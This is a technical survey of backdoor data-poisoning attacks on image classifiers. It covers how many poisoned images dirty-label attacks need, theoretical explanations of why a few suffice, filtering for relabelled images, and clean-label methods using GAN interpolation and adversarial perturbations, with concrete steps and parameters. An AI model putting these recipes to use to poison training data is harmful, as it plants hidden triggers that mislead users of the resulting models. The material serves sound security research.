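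Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks on VGG-Face, a 38-layer network. They kept the first 37 layers as its developers had trained them, on clean images of other people, and trained only the last layer on the poisoned data. Most of the attacks became harder. The Hello Kitty trigger, blended at 0.05 in training and 0.2 at test, needed 1,154 images to reach 92.7%, compared with 230 images to reach 95.7% on DeepID. Solid sunglasses needed 230 images instead of 57 to pass 90%. But the random-pattern attack became much easier, reaching 99.86% with 11 images. The first 37 layers presumably already responded strongly to that pattern, so the last layer only had to connect the response to a name.

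### The corner pattern on CIFAR-10

Gu and colleagues had little reason to look for the smallest number of poisoned images needed, because their attacker controlled the training. Tsipras and colleagues examined this when they reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10 with a residual network, a common type of deep convolutional network in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers. About 75 relabelled images, or 0.15% of the 50,000 in the training set, were enough to make the attack very effective.

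The minimum could be somewhat lower than 75, since the next smaller number tested was 20. Even so, 75 is about one-eightieth of the smallest number in the original digit experiments, and CIFAR-10 photographs are much more varied than MNIST digits.

### Why other measurements are higher

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, poisoned 400, 800 and 1,600 of 8,000 MNIST training images (5%, 10% and 20%), and did the same with Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. They stamped a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of each poisoned image and relabelled the image as class 0. Attack success rates ranged from 96.67% to 100%. The attack already worked at 5%, the lowest rate they tried, so these results don't show the minimum number of images it needs.

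Two of the classifiers were linear models, which multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results, and the third was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. None was a convolutional network, so the trigger is easy to learn even without filters or layers. On MNIST, part of the reason is that the corner is otherwise always black, so a linear model can give those nine pixels any weight without affecting its answers on ordinary digits. Khan and Abusaqer also rescaled each pixel by its standard deviation before training the linear models. If a pixel is white in 5% of images and black in the rest, this puts white about 4.4 standard deviations above average, a very strong signal.

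*The Eminence in Shadow* reports the highest minimum. Its table lists the poisoning rate that each of ten attacks needs to exceed 90% success, and the rate is 7% for both BadNets and Chen and colleagues' blended attack. The paper's default dataset is CIFAR-10, where 7% is 3,500 images, about 47 times as many as Tsipras and colleagues used.

Both figures can't be the minimum for the same attack under the same conditions, and the 7% is hard to interpret because the table doesn't give the trigger size or training settings. The paper's text also gives a range of 0.5% to 7% for BadNets, the blended attack and WaNet, but the table lists WaNet at 10%. The 7% is not a general minimum for dirty-label attacks, because two others in the table need only 0.5% and 0.3%, or 250 and 150 images on CIFAR-10.

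| Test | Data and model | Trigger | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Faces, DeepID | Medium glasses | 57 | about 0.01% | around 90% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | CIFAR-10, residual network | 3 by 3 corner pattern | about 75 | 0.15% | "very successful" |
| Khan and Abusaqer | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, simple classifiers | 3 by 3 white square | 400 (fewest tried) | 5% | 96.7–100% |
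| *The Eminence in Shadow* | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (defaults) | BadNets, details not in the table | 3,500 | 7% | over 90% |

Data augmentation could explain part of the gap on CIFAR-10, if the 7% comes from training with it and the 0.15% from training without it. Many developers augment their data by randomly flipping and cropping the images during training. A flip moves a trigger from one corner to the other, and a crop can cut it off. When Tsipras and colleagues added augmentation to their own clean-label attack, a trigger in one corner became almost useless. They did not report the same comparison for the dirty-label attack, where the false labels might make the network learn the trigger anyway.

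The network and the length of training also matter. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) took two pretrained residual networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, and trained them further on a partly poisoned version of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The trigger was a faint pattern over the whole image, and the attack aimed to have images of each class classified as the next, as in Gu and colleagues' all-to-all attack. The table gives the success rates in per cent with two different shares of the training set poisoned.

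| Network | Passes through the data | 5% poisoned | 15% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 41.6 | 88.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 52.6 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72.0 | 94.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 80.7 | 95.1 |

At 5%, the larger network was about 30 points more vulnerable after the same amount of training, but at 15% the gap was only about six points. The choice of network therefore matters most when the attacker has barely enough poisoned images. Even 5% can be too little when the trigger is faint and the task is harder than producing one fixed answer. The larger network also had higher clean accuracy, around 98% to 99%, so a user choosing by accuracy would have picked the network that learned the backdoor best.

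### How a few false labels outweigh thousands of correct ones

Seventy-five poisoned images among 50,000 can have a large effect on training because the images that a network gets wrong influence it most. Suppose the network has learned the real task and gives the correct label of each clean image a probability of 99%. The loss on each clean image is then about 0.01, or roughly 500 in total. If the network gives the false label of each poisoned image a probability of 1%, the loss on each is about 4.6, or 345 for all 75. The poisoned images are 0.15% of the data but would account for about 40% of the total loss.

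Training also repeats each poisoned image many times. Tsipras and colleagues trained for the equivalent of 100 passes through CIFAR-10. With 75 poisoned images in the set, poisoned images would appear 7,500 times in total, or about once every 13 steps on average.

The 75 pictures show different things, and the trigger is the only feature that all of them share and the clean images lack. Any change to the weights that links the trigger to the target class lowers the loss on all 75 at once and has almost no effect on the loss for clean images. The network could in principle memorise the pictures one by one instead, but memorising one picture lowers the loss only on that picture. Training therefore favours the general rule, which also applies to new images with the trigger. The argument depends on the false label, because a network can classify a correctly labelled picture without using the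 trigger.

### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by gradually increasing the weight of the poisoned images. They trained each classifier to minimise

$$L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \beta\, L_{\text{poisoned}}(w) + \lambda\, \Omega(w)$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ and $L_{\text{poisoned}}$ are the losses on the clean and poisoned training images for a classifier with weights $w$. The poisoned images have no effect at $\beta = 0$ and count fully at $\beta = 1$. The last term is a penalty, such as the sum of the squared weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Using such a penalty is called regularisation, and a strong one keeps the classifier simple.

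A backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test images, measured against the attacker's labels, changes as $\beta$ rises. If the curve drops steeply near $\beta = 0$, the classifier learns the backdoor even when the poisoned images have little weight in training. Cinà and colleagues rescaled the initial slope to lie between −1 and 1, where 1 means very fast learning and 0 means none.

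Most of the tests trained simple classifiers on 1,500 images to tell two classes apart, such as 7s and 1s, with poisoning rates of 1%, 10% and 20%. The curves became steeper with more poisoned images, a larger or more visible trigger, and a weaker penalty. Classifiers that were flexible enough learned quickly from a small number of poisoned images. Doubling the width of the square trigger from 3 to 6 pixels on MNIST, or from 8 to 16 on CIFAR-10, also sped up learning.

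The penalty matters because a linear classifier has to increase some of its weights to respond to the trigger. In a classifier for 7s and 1s, Cinà and colleagues found that the weights had grown in the bottom right corner, where the trigger was. A larger weight adds the same penalty however many poisoned images there are, but it reduces the loss more when there are more of them. With a strong penalty and few poisoned images, learning the trigger would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the loss. Cinà and colleagues found settings where a classifier had high accuracy on clean images and still mostly ignored the trigger, though there were fewer such settings when the trigger was larger or more visible.

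They also looked for the seven training images that most influenced a classifier's answer on a test image. Many of these contained the trigger when the classifier was flexible, but not when it was heavily regularised. This supports the view that a flexible classifier relies on the poisoned images themselves.

The evidence for deep networks is weaker. The estimated slope was above 0.995 for every residual network tested, including the ResNet-18 on which the attack worked only 41.6% of the time. Since the slope can be close to its maximum even when the attack usually fails, it reveals little about how many poisoned images a deep network needs. The success rates are more informative, and they support the claim that the poisoning rate and the size of the network matter.

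A linear classifier cannot learn to swap two classes with a single trigger, because the same patch adds the same amount to the score of every image and so can only push images towards one class. Cinà and colleagues wanted triggered 7s to become 1s and triggered 1s to become 7s, so they had to use a different trigger for each class. Gu and colleagues' network could increase every digit by one with a single trigger because its response to the trigger could depend on the rest of the image.

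### Shifting the boundary between classes

*The Eminence in Shadow* gives a mathematical argument for why very few poisoned images can be enough. It concerns images near the boundary between two classes, where the network scores the original class only slightly above the target. Let $g$ be the difference between the two scores. Each of $k$ poisoned images labelled as the target reduces this difference by $\mu$ on average, and the network predicts the target class once the total reduction exceeds $g$.

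The argument assumes that the effects of the poisoned images are independent and that none is larger than a limit $B$. A standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, then limits the chance that the total falls below half its expected value:

$$P\left(\text{total reduction} < \tfrac{1}{2}k\mu\right) \le e^{-k(\mu/B)^2/8}$$

If $k\mu/2$ exceeds $g$, the attack can fail only when the total falls short in this way, and the probability of this shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. The damage to clean accuracy grows only in proportion to $k/N$, where $N$ is the size of the training set. In the paper's experiments, five to ten poisoned images near the boundary made the network assign such images to the target class more than 95% of the time.

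The argument assumes that each poisoned image helps the attacker on average, which is much of what needs explaining. It also assumes a loss function with a single, well-defined minimum, which deep networks do not have. By the paper's approximation, the effect of one poisoned image is proportional to $1/N$, so $\mu$ is smaller in a larger training set. More poisoned images are then needed to overcome the same lead $g$, and a handful is enough only if $g$ is already close to zero.

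The paper's attack tries to do this. Before poisoning the data, the attacker uses a surrogate model to compute a faint trigger that gives very different images nearly the same features, close to the boundaries between classes. With this trigger, five relabelled images, or 0.01% of CIFAR-10, gave a success rate of 99.4% on a ResNet-18 when the attacker knew the network's design. An ordinary square in the corner does not move images to a boundary beforehand, so the argument does not explain why 75 images with such a square were enough.

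### A trigger in a model simple enough to solve

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, asked how much stronger a trigger has to be when there are fewer poisoned examples. They used a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its data form a Gaussian mixture of two equal-sized classes, with normally distributed noise around centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Here $\mu$ is a position, not the average effect in the previous argument.

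The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, moves each point a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction $v$, and gives it the other class's label. The direction $v$ is the trigger and $\alpha$ is its strength. Since $\pi$ is a share of one class, it is twice the poisoned share of the whole training set. The main results concern a hidden trigger, one that is unrelated to the difference between the classes and so does not already fool a clean classifier.

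The classifier is a single quadratic neuron:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \frac{\gamma}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + b$$

The sign of $f(x)$ decides the class. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second is $\gamma/2$ times the square of how far $x$ lies along a direction $u$. Training sets $w$, $\gamma$ and $b$ to minimise the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and the label, which is +1 or −1.

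Seddik and Seddik compared the cases with and without feature learning. Without feature learning, $\gamma$ is zero and only the linear part remains, which represents a network whose inner layers stay fixed while training adjusts the output. With feature learning, $u$ is aligned with the trigger, as if the network had developed a detector for it.

In the linear case, the poisoned points change the weight along the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$, because there are $\pi$ of them and each has moved by $\alpha$. At test time, the trigger also moves a point by $\alpha$. The classifier multiplies this distance by the weight, so the trigger changes the output by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$.

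In the quadratic case, the poisoned points make $\gamma$ proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The neuron then multiplies this by the square of a triggered point's distance along $u$, which is about $\alpha^2$, so the output changes by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the attack equally successful as $\pi$ becomes small, the attacker has to keep these products constant, which gives

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \text{ without feature learning}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \text{ with it}$$

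With 100 times fewer poisoned examples, the trigger has to be 10 times stronger in the linear case (the square root of 100) and about 3.2 times stronger in the quadratic case (the fourth root of 100).

The full formulas also give the strength itself. Let $S$ be the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between them, in standard deviations of the noise, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative normal distribution. If the noise is the same in all directions and has a standard deviation of one, then for small $\pi$ the attack success rate approaches

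$$\Phi\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi\alpha^2}{\pi\alpha^2+2}\right) \quad\text{or}\quad \Phi\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi\alpha^4}{\pi\alpha^4+4}\right)$$

The first formula is for the linear case and the second is for the quadratic one. When $S$ = 1.5, clean accuracy is 93%. The table shows the trigger strength, in standard deviations of the noise, that each formula requires for a 90% attack success rate at this $S$.

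| Poisoned share of the source class | Without feature learning | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

In both cases, clean accuracy stays almost the same when $\pi$ is small, because the poisoning makes one class slightly easier to recognise and the other harder by the same amount. The attack success rate also has the same upper limit, about 98.5% in this example. Feature learning lets the attacker approach that limit with a much weaker trigger.

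A trigger's effectiveness also depends on its direction. In Seddik and Seddik's formula, its effective strength is $\alpha$ divided by the standard deviation of the data in that direction, so for a given $\alpha$ the trigger is most effective where the data hardly vary. They write the opposite, that a trigger is more effective along a direction in which the data already vary a lot. The experiments on MNIST agree with the formula, since the corner pixels never vary there and a small white square is very easy to learn.

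### From one neuron to a deep network

Seddik and Seddik tested the theory on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from three image datasets. For handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, they measured the average and spread of each class, drew 10,000 artificial points from a Gaussian mixture with the same values, and trained on those instead of the digits themselves. With 1% of the source class poisoned (about 50 points) and a trigger strength of 1, the attack success rate was 0.97 with feature learning and 0.15 without it.

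The contrast between 0.97 and 0.15 probably overstates the effect of feature learning on the backdoor. Clean accuracy also differed, at 0.97 with feature learning and 0.85 without, whereas the theory predicts nearly equal values, so the two models must differ in more than the trigger detector. The synthetic data allow a fairer comparison because clean accuracy was 0.93 in both cases. With 1% of the source class poisoned, feature learning still helped the attacker, but only when the trigger was fairly strong. At a trigger strength of 1, the attack's success rate was 0.08 on both models. At a strength of 3 it was 0.30 with feature learning and 0.14 without, and at 5 it was 0.70 and 0.33.

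The predicted exponents of about −1/4 and −1/2 fitted the simulations on all four datasets, for poisoned shares between 1% and 36% of the source class. Chen and colleagues' experiments used lower rates than these. Seddik and Seddik also trained a real neural network, both with frozen features and with trainable ones. The network with trainable features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate. This supports the direction of the effect in real networks but is weaker evidence for the exact exponents.

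Chen and colleagues' results with the random pattern allow a rough check. With a blend ratio of 0.1 in both training and testing, 1,154 poisoned images gave a success rate of 44.9%. With a ratio of 0.2 in both, 115 images gave 53.7%. Doubling the strength therefore slightly more than made up for a tenfold cut in poisoned images. The laws predict that it would make up for a fourfold cut without feature learning and a 16-fold cut with it. DeepID learned its features from the poisoned data, and its result is closer to the second prediction. But this is one comparison on one network, and blending also fades the face, which the theory does not include.

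The theory fits VGG-Face less well. Chen and colleagues froze all but its last layer, so under the theory it should have needed more poisoned images or a stronger trigger. It did for Hello Kitty and the sunglasses, but the random pattern needed only 11 images. In Seddik and Seddik's model, a frozen feature points in a random direction and hardly responds to the trigger. The features of a trained network are not random, and some of them may respond strongly to a pattern that was not in their original training data.

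A single neuron also leaves out most of what happens in a deep network, since it has no layers or filters and separates only two classes. Seddik and Seddik set $u$ to match the trigger instead of letting training find it. In a separate test, with $S$ = 1.5 and 10% of the source class poisoned, they let training choose the direction. The overlap between the learned direction and the trigger's was 0.95 out of 1 for a moderately strong trigger, but fell to 0.64 for a trigger four times as strong. According to the theory, feature learning dominates even without a perfect match, once the overlap exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$, which is 0.32 when $\pi$ is 1% and 0.1 when $\pi$ is 0.01%.

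The model also assumes unlimited training data, so it describes the fraction of examples that are poisoned but not their number. Seddik and Seddik connect their result to a finding about language models, where the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as the training data grew. Under their law, however, if the attacker keeps the same number of poisoned examples while the dataset becomes 100 times larger, $\pi$ falls by a factor of 100 and the trigger has to be 3.2 times stronger. For a trigger of fixed strength, the theory requires the number of poisoned images to grow in proportion to the dataset, with or without feature learning.

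## What goes wrong for the attacker when labels must stay correct?

A dirty-label attack needs few images, but most of them have visibly wrong labels. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry introduced the first clean-label backdoor attack in their 2018 manuscript, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*. They began by testing how easily a defender could find the mislabeled images. They then tried stamping the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, which keeps the labels correct, but this mostly failed.

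### Finding relabelled images

In the first test, the defender has 1,024 trusted images that were carefully checked or came from a reliable source. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on these alone and ran it on a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. They recorded the probability the classifier gave to each image's label. A very low probability suggests that the label does not fit the image.

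Most of the poisoned images got a probability near zero. Turner and colleagues found more than 20 of the 100 poisoned images among the 300 with the lowest probabilities, all of them clearly mislabelled. A random sample of 300 images would contain 0.6 poisoned ones on average, so searching by lowest probability found more than 30 times as many.

Finding one poisoned picture can expose the whole attack. Its wrong label could be an ordinary mistake, but the picture also has a black-and-white square in the corner, which the defender can search for in the rest of the dataset.

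The filter does not stop the attack without that further search. Nearly 80 poisoned images were outside the 300, and about 75 relabelled images had been enough for a very effective backdoor on the same dataset, so a defender who deleted only the poisoned images in the first 300 might still train a backdoored network. Somebody also has to look through the 300, because more than nine in ten were ordinary images and deleting them all would remove mostly good data. There were presumably so many ordinary images because a classifier trained on so little data makes many mistakes.

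Newer checks for wrong labels rank images more accurately. But Dey and Islam (2026) found in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* that a check with a better detection score can still leave a stronger backdoor after retraining.

Turner and colleagues accepted that a filter might flag their poisoned images, but wanted anyone who then inspected them to find nothing wrong with the labels. Standard datasets contain many poor-quality pictures, so an odd-looking aeroplane labelled "aeroplane" is unlikely to arouse suspicion.

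### Stamping correctly labelled images

The simplest way to keep the labels correct is to stamp the trigger on some images of the target class and change nothing else. Turner and colleagues tried this plain clean-label baseline on CIFAR-10 with each of the ten classes as the target, stamping between 20 and 5,000 images. They used the fully visible corner pattern and trained without data augmentation, which favoured the attacker.

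Even with 1,250 stamped images, the clean-label baseline's attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes. Those images made up a quarter of the class and were about 17 times as many as the dirty-label attack needed. With 75 images, the baseline's success rate was close to 0% when the target was aeroplanes. Tsipras and colleagues describe the baseline as ineffective below 300 images.

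Turner and colleagues give two reasons why the attack works poorly when labels stay correct. The network can recognise a stamped aeroplane without relying on the trigger. Also, only a small fraction of the images carry the trigger, so it has little effect on training and becomes only weakly linked to the target class. The first reason is more convincing, since 75 relabelled images are an even smaller fraction and they do affect training.

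Stamping the trigger on the entire class does not solve the problem. When Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class, the network learned to recognise the class only by the trigger. Its accuracy on clean images fell by up to ten percentage points, which a user would probably notice.

### How hard each image pushes

A simplified example shows how much the label matters. Suppose that aeroplanes are the target class and that the network adds a number $w$ to the aeroplane score whenever the trigger is present. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to "aeroplane" for a poisoned image with that label. The cross-entropy loss on the image is $-\ln p$, and its slope with respect to $w$ is

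$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial w} = -(1-p)$$

During training, each poisoned image therefore raises $w$ by an amount proportional to $1-p$. The closer the network already is to the right answer, the less the image strengthens the trigger. The table gives invented values of $p$ for three poisoned images, all labelled "aeroplane", at the start of training and after the network has learned to recognise the classes.

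| Poisoned image | p at the start | Push at the start (1 − p) | p later | Push later (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat relabelled "aeroplane" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary aeroplane | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Aeroplane made hard to recognise | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

An untrained network gives each of the ten classes a probability of roughly 0.10, so at first all three images influence training equally. Their influence becomes unequal as the network learns what cats and aeroplanes look like. By the later stage, it takes about 20 ordinary aeroplanes to match the influence of one relabelled cat. An aeroplane that remains hard to recognise keeps nearly all of its influence without a false label, which is the idea behind Turner and colleagues' own attack.

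The images also differ in how far they can raise $w$. If the network gives the cat a probability of 0.01 for "aeroplane" and 0.99 for "cat", the cat score is ahead by ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. The network can fit the false label through the trigger only by raising $w$ above 4.6, and a value that large will also make it classify many other cats with the trigger as aeroplanes. The ordinary aeroplane stops raising $w$ long before then, because the network already classifies it correctly. If $w$ reaches only 1, adding the trigger to a new picture of a cat raises its aeroplane probability from 1% to less than 3%. The network has then linked the trigger to the class, but too weakly for the trigger to work as a backdoor.

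A real network has no single weight for the trigger, so it has to build a detector over several layers while its other weights are changing. The gradient from an ordinary aeroplane image never reaches zero, so enough stamped images and enough training could in principle produce a strong link between the trigger and the class, although the usual penalty on large weights works against this. All images produce large gradients at the start, so a trigger that the network can learn faster than the real content might become strong before the gradients from ordinary images shrink. The baseline should therefore do better with conspicuous triggers and with target classes that are hard to recognise.

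Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested the role of difficulty in *Wicked Oddities*. They ranked the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 by how far a trained network's probabilities were from the correct answer. In each of four trials, they stamped faint stripes across the whole picture on 500 of these images, 10% of the class. They drew the 500 from the whole class in one trial, and from the hardest 70%, 40% and 10% in the others. The attack succeeded more often when the images were harder. The trigger, the labels and the number of images were the same each time, so the result supports the explanation, though hard images may also be unusual in other ways.

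### Other triggers, networks and datasets

Turner and colleagues tested the baseline with one trigger, one network design and one dataset, so Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) set out to check the result in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*. They ran 768 experiments with both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, using two convolutional networks and 25 to 850 poisoned images. The trigger was a square 4, 8 or 12 pixels across, made of randomly coloured pixels on CIFAR-10 and random grey pixels on Fashion-MNIST.

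On Fashion-MNIST, the baseline was weak even with the largest square, which covers 18% of the picture, and using more than 300 images barely helped. It worked much better on CIFAR-10, especially with larger squares. Each increase in the number of images noticeably raised the success rate with the smallest square, but going from 575 to 850 images brought no noticeable gain with the largest. The dirty-label attack reached 100% on both datasets with 300 or more images.

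Koffas and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 trigger was easier to learn because it had three colour channels instead of one. The choice of target class may also have mattered. They used class 5 in both datasets, which is dogs in CIFAR-10 and sandals in Fashion-MNIST. Networks often confuse dogs with cats, so stamped dogs would keep strengthening the network's response to the trigger for longer during training than stamped sandals would. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations because they used only one target class per dataset, and Koffas and colleagues call their findings indications, not definitive conclusions.

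Nguyen and colleagues also measured the baseline to compare it with their own method. They stamped a trigger on randomly chosen images of one class in CIFAR-10 and in GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The trigger was a small patch, a blended picture like Chen and colleagues' Hello Kitty, or the faint stripes. The table shows the attack success rates in per cent. On CIFAR-10, the three shares of the target class correspond to 250, 500 and 1,000 images.

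| Dataset and network | Trigger | 5% of class | 10% of class | 20% of class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Patch | 30.8 | 45.0 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | Patch | 63.2 | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Blended picture | 28.9 | 37.6 | 44.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Stripes | 50.3 | 60.5 | 78.5 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | Patch | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | Blended picture | 36.4 | 41.5 | 48.9 |
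| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | Stripes | 47.6 | 48.1 | 48.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the patch did far better here than in Turner and colleagues' experiments. The attack succeeded 78.3% of the time with 1,000 stamped aeroplane images, and 63.2% of the time with 250 against VGG19, an older design without shortcuts between layers. Calling the baseline "ineffective" in general is therefore too strong, but it still needed several times as many images as the dirty-label attack to reach these rates.

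The patch failed almost completely on traffic signs, and stamping four times as many images made hardly any difference. This fits the example above, because the networks classified about 99% of clean signs correctly and so had little left to learn from a stamped one. But with the same signs and network, the stripes worked on nearly half of the images, so the type of trigger must matter as well as the difficulty of the images. Stripes and blended pictures change the whole image, which may make them easier for the network to learn than a patch in one place.

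Success rates for the patch vary even within a single paper, so any one figure for this baseline is weak evidence. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports rates of 37.2% in one table and 20.5% in another for stamping the patch on 500 random CIFAR-10 images of the target class. The rate was 34.1% with 1,250 images and, in a separate test of defences, 18.8% with 1,500. The pattern on the patch may partly explain the variation, since the paper also reports that black-and-white patches work much better than patches of a single colour.

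Two faint triggers that reduce the number of colours in the image succeeded only 1.4% and 1.2% of the time with 500 stamped images, little more than ordinary misclassification would produce. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images each, the patch succeeded 7.5% of the time with 100 stamped images and 51.5% of the time with 250, which is half of the class.

Poisoning a large share of the target class is not enough if the class is small. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, stamped a trigger on 20% of the target-class images in six small datasets and got attack success rates between 0.5% and 11.4%. In one dataset, a version of CIFAR-10 cut down to 100 images per class, they stamped only 20 images and got a success rate of 8.4%.

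Even these low figures may overstate the effect, because Xiang and colleagues apparently count test images that already belong to the target class. A network with no backdoor would then score about 10% on ten equally sized classes and about 0.5% on their dataset of 196 car models, where the patch scored exactly 0.5%. The patch seems to have had no effect in either case, but they tuned all the attacks to be hard to see, which may have weakened the patch.

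A different trigger can work with equally few images, without changing them in any other way. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a success rate of up to 95.7% on the full CIFAR-10 dataset by adding a faint checkerboard to 20 correctly labelled images.

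## How does the first clean-label backdoor attack work?

Turner and colleagues made images of the target class harder to recognise before adding the trigger, so that the network would learn to rely on the trigger. Dao, Doan and Wong, in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, credit them with pioneering clean-label backdoor attacks. Tsipras and colleagues point out that earlier clean-label poisoning could only change a network's answers on particular test images.

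The attack has four steps:

1. Choose a target class and pick some of its training images at random.
2. Alter each image so that a network finds it harder to classify but a person still sees the same object.
3. Add the trigger to the altered image.
4. Put the result in the training set in place of the original, with the original label.

The trigger goes on last, so the alteration cannot distort it. At test time, the attacker adds only the trigger.

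This attack replaces training images with poisoned versions, so the dataset stays the same size, whereas Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks code* (Turner, Tsipras and Madry, 2019) provides harder versions of all 50,000 images, so others can repeat the attack without computing them. The code has an option to poison the images that a classifier is least sure of, but the script that builds the poisoned datasets does not use it. Nguyen and colleagues later showed that choosing hard images helps.

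Turner and colleagues tried two ways of making the images harder to classify. One uses a generative network to move each image partway towards another class, and the other adds an adversarial perturbation.

### Moving an image towards another class

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$, called a latent vector, into an image, and the second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Similar vectors give similar images, so moving gradually from one vector to another smoothly changes the first image into the second. Averaging the pixels of a frog image and a horse image would instead produce something more like a double exposure.

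The attacker has images and needs the vectors that produce them. For an image $x_1$ from the target class and an image $x_2$ from another class, the attacker searches for

$$z_i = \underset{z}{\arg\min}\; \lVert x_i - G(z) \rVert_2, \qquad i = 1, 2$$

The double bars stand for the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all pixels and colours. The search keeps the generator fixed and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent, in 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.1. The attacker then mixes the two vectors and generates the altered image:

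$$x_\tau = G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau\, z_2\big)$$

At $\tau$ = 0 the generator reproduces the target-class image, and at $\tau$ = 1 it reproduces the other image. Both versions of the paper print the formula with the two weights swapped, which would make an image at $\tau$ = 0.2 mostly the wrong class. The example pictures in both versions follow the order used here.

Turner and colleagues used a Wasserstein GAN, a common variant, and trained it on only the two classes involved because this improved the images. However, Tsipras and colleagues report that a single GAN for all the classes gave similar results. The reproductions at $\tau$ = 0 still looked noticeably different from the originals.

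They tested $\tau$ values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with deer as the target class. Below 0.2, the attack did about as well as stamping the trigger on unaltered deer. From 0.2 upwards, it did much better with 300 poisoned images. The images usually remained plausible up to 0.2, so that was the only tested value that clearly helped the attack and usually kept the label believable. The result at $\tau$ = 0 suggests that the GAN's imperfect copying is not enough to make the attack work.

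### Raising a surrogate model's loss

In the second method, the attacker adds adversarial perturbations to training images, rather than to test images as is usual, so that the victim's network will have trouble learning from the real content.

The victim's network does not exist yet, so the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and relies on it to transfer. For a target-class image $x$ with correct label $c$, the attacker looks for the nearby image on which the surrogate does worst:

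$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\lVert x' - x \rVert_p \,\le\, \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x', c)$$

Here $L$ is the surrogate's loss, $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation bound and $p$ identifies the norm that measures the change. The attacker can use any change that lowers the surrogate's probability for the correct label, without targeting a particular wrong class.

There is no formula for the best $x'$, so Turner and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which shows how to change the image so that the loss rises fastest. In the usual form of the method for the ℓ2 norm, the update is

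$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\left(x_k + \alpha\,\frac{g_k}{\lVert g_k \rVert_2}\right)$$

At each step, the attacker moves the image a distance $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient. If the total change is longer than $\varepsilon$, the projection $\Pi$ shortens it to $\varepsilon$. Tsipras and colleagues used 100 steps with $\alpha = 1.5\varepsilon/100$. Their main experiments set $\varepsilon$ to 300, so each step had a length of 4.5. If the image moved in a straight line, it would reach the limit after 67 steps, and the attacker could use the remaining 33 to search for an image with a higher loss at that distance.

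An $\varepsilon$ of 300 limits the combined change to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each of which can run from 0 to 255. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value moves by about 5.4, or 2% of the scale. The attacker could instead turn one colour value from 0 to 255 and still change another by up to 158.

The surrogate was adversarially trained, meaning it had trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This makes a network harder to fool with faint noise. Large perturbations computed on such a network tend to resemble real features of other classes, so an altered aeroplane may start to look like a bird or a ship. When Turner and colleagues compared this surrogate with an ordinary one, the two gave similar results at $\varepsilon$ = 300 but very different ones at higher bounds such as 600, where the resemblance to other classes is stronger.

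### Choosing the size of the perturbation

Turner and colleagues tested six bounds with aeroplanes as the target class, three on the ℓ2 norm and three on the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ bound of 8 allows every value to change by up to 8. The table combines their results for 75 poisoned images with their description of how the images looked.

| ℓ2 bound | Change per value if spread evenly | ℓ∞ bound | Appearance | Success with 75 images |
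|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5.4 | 8 | Little different, even beside the original | Lower |
| 600 | 10.8 | 16 | In rare cases, seems to show another class | Over 70% |
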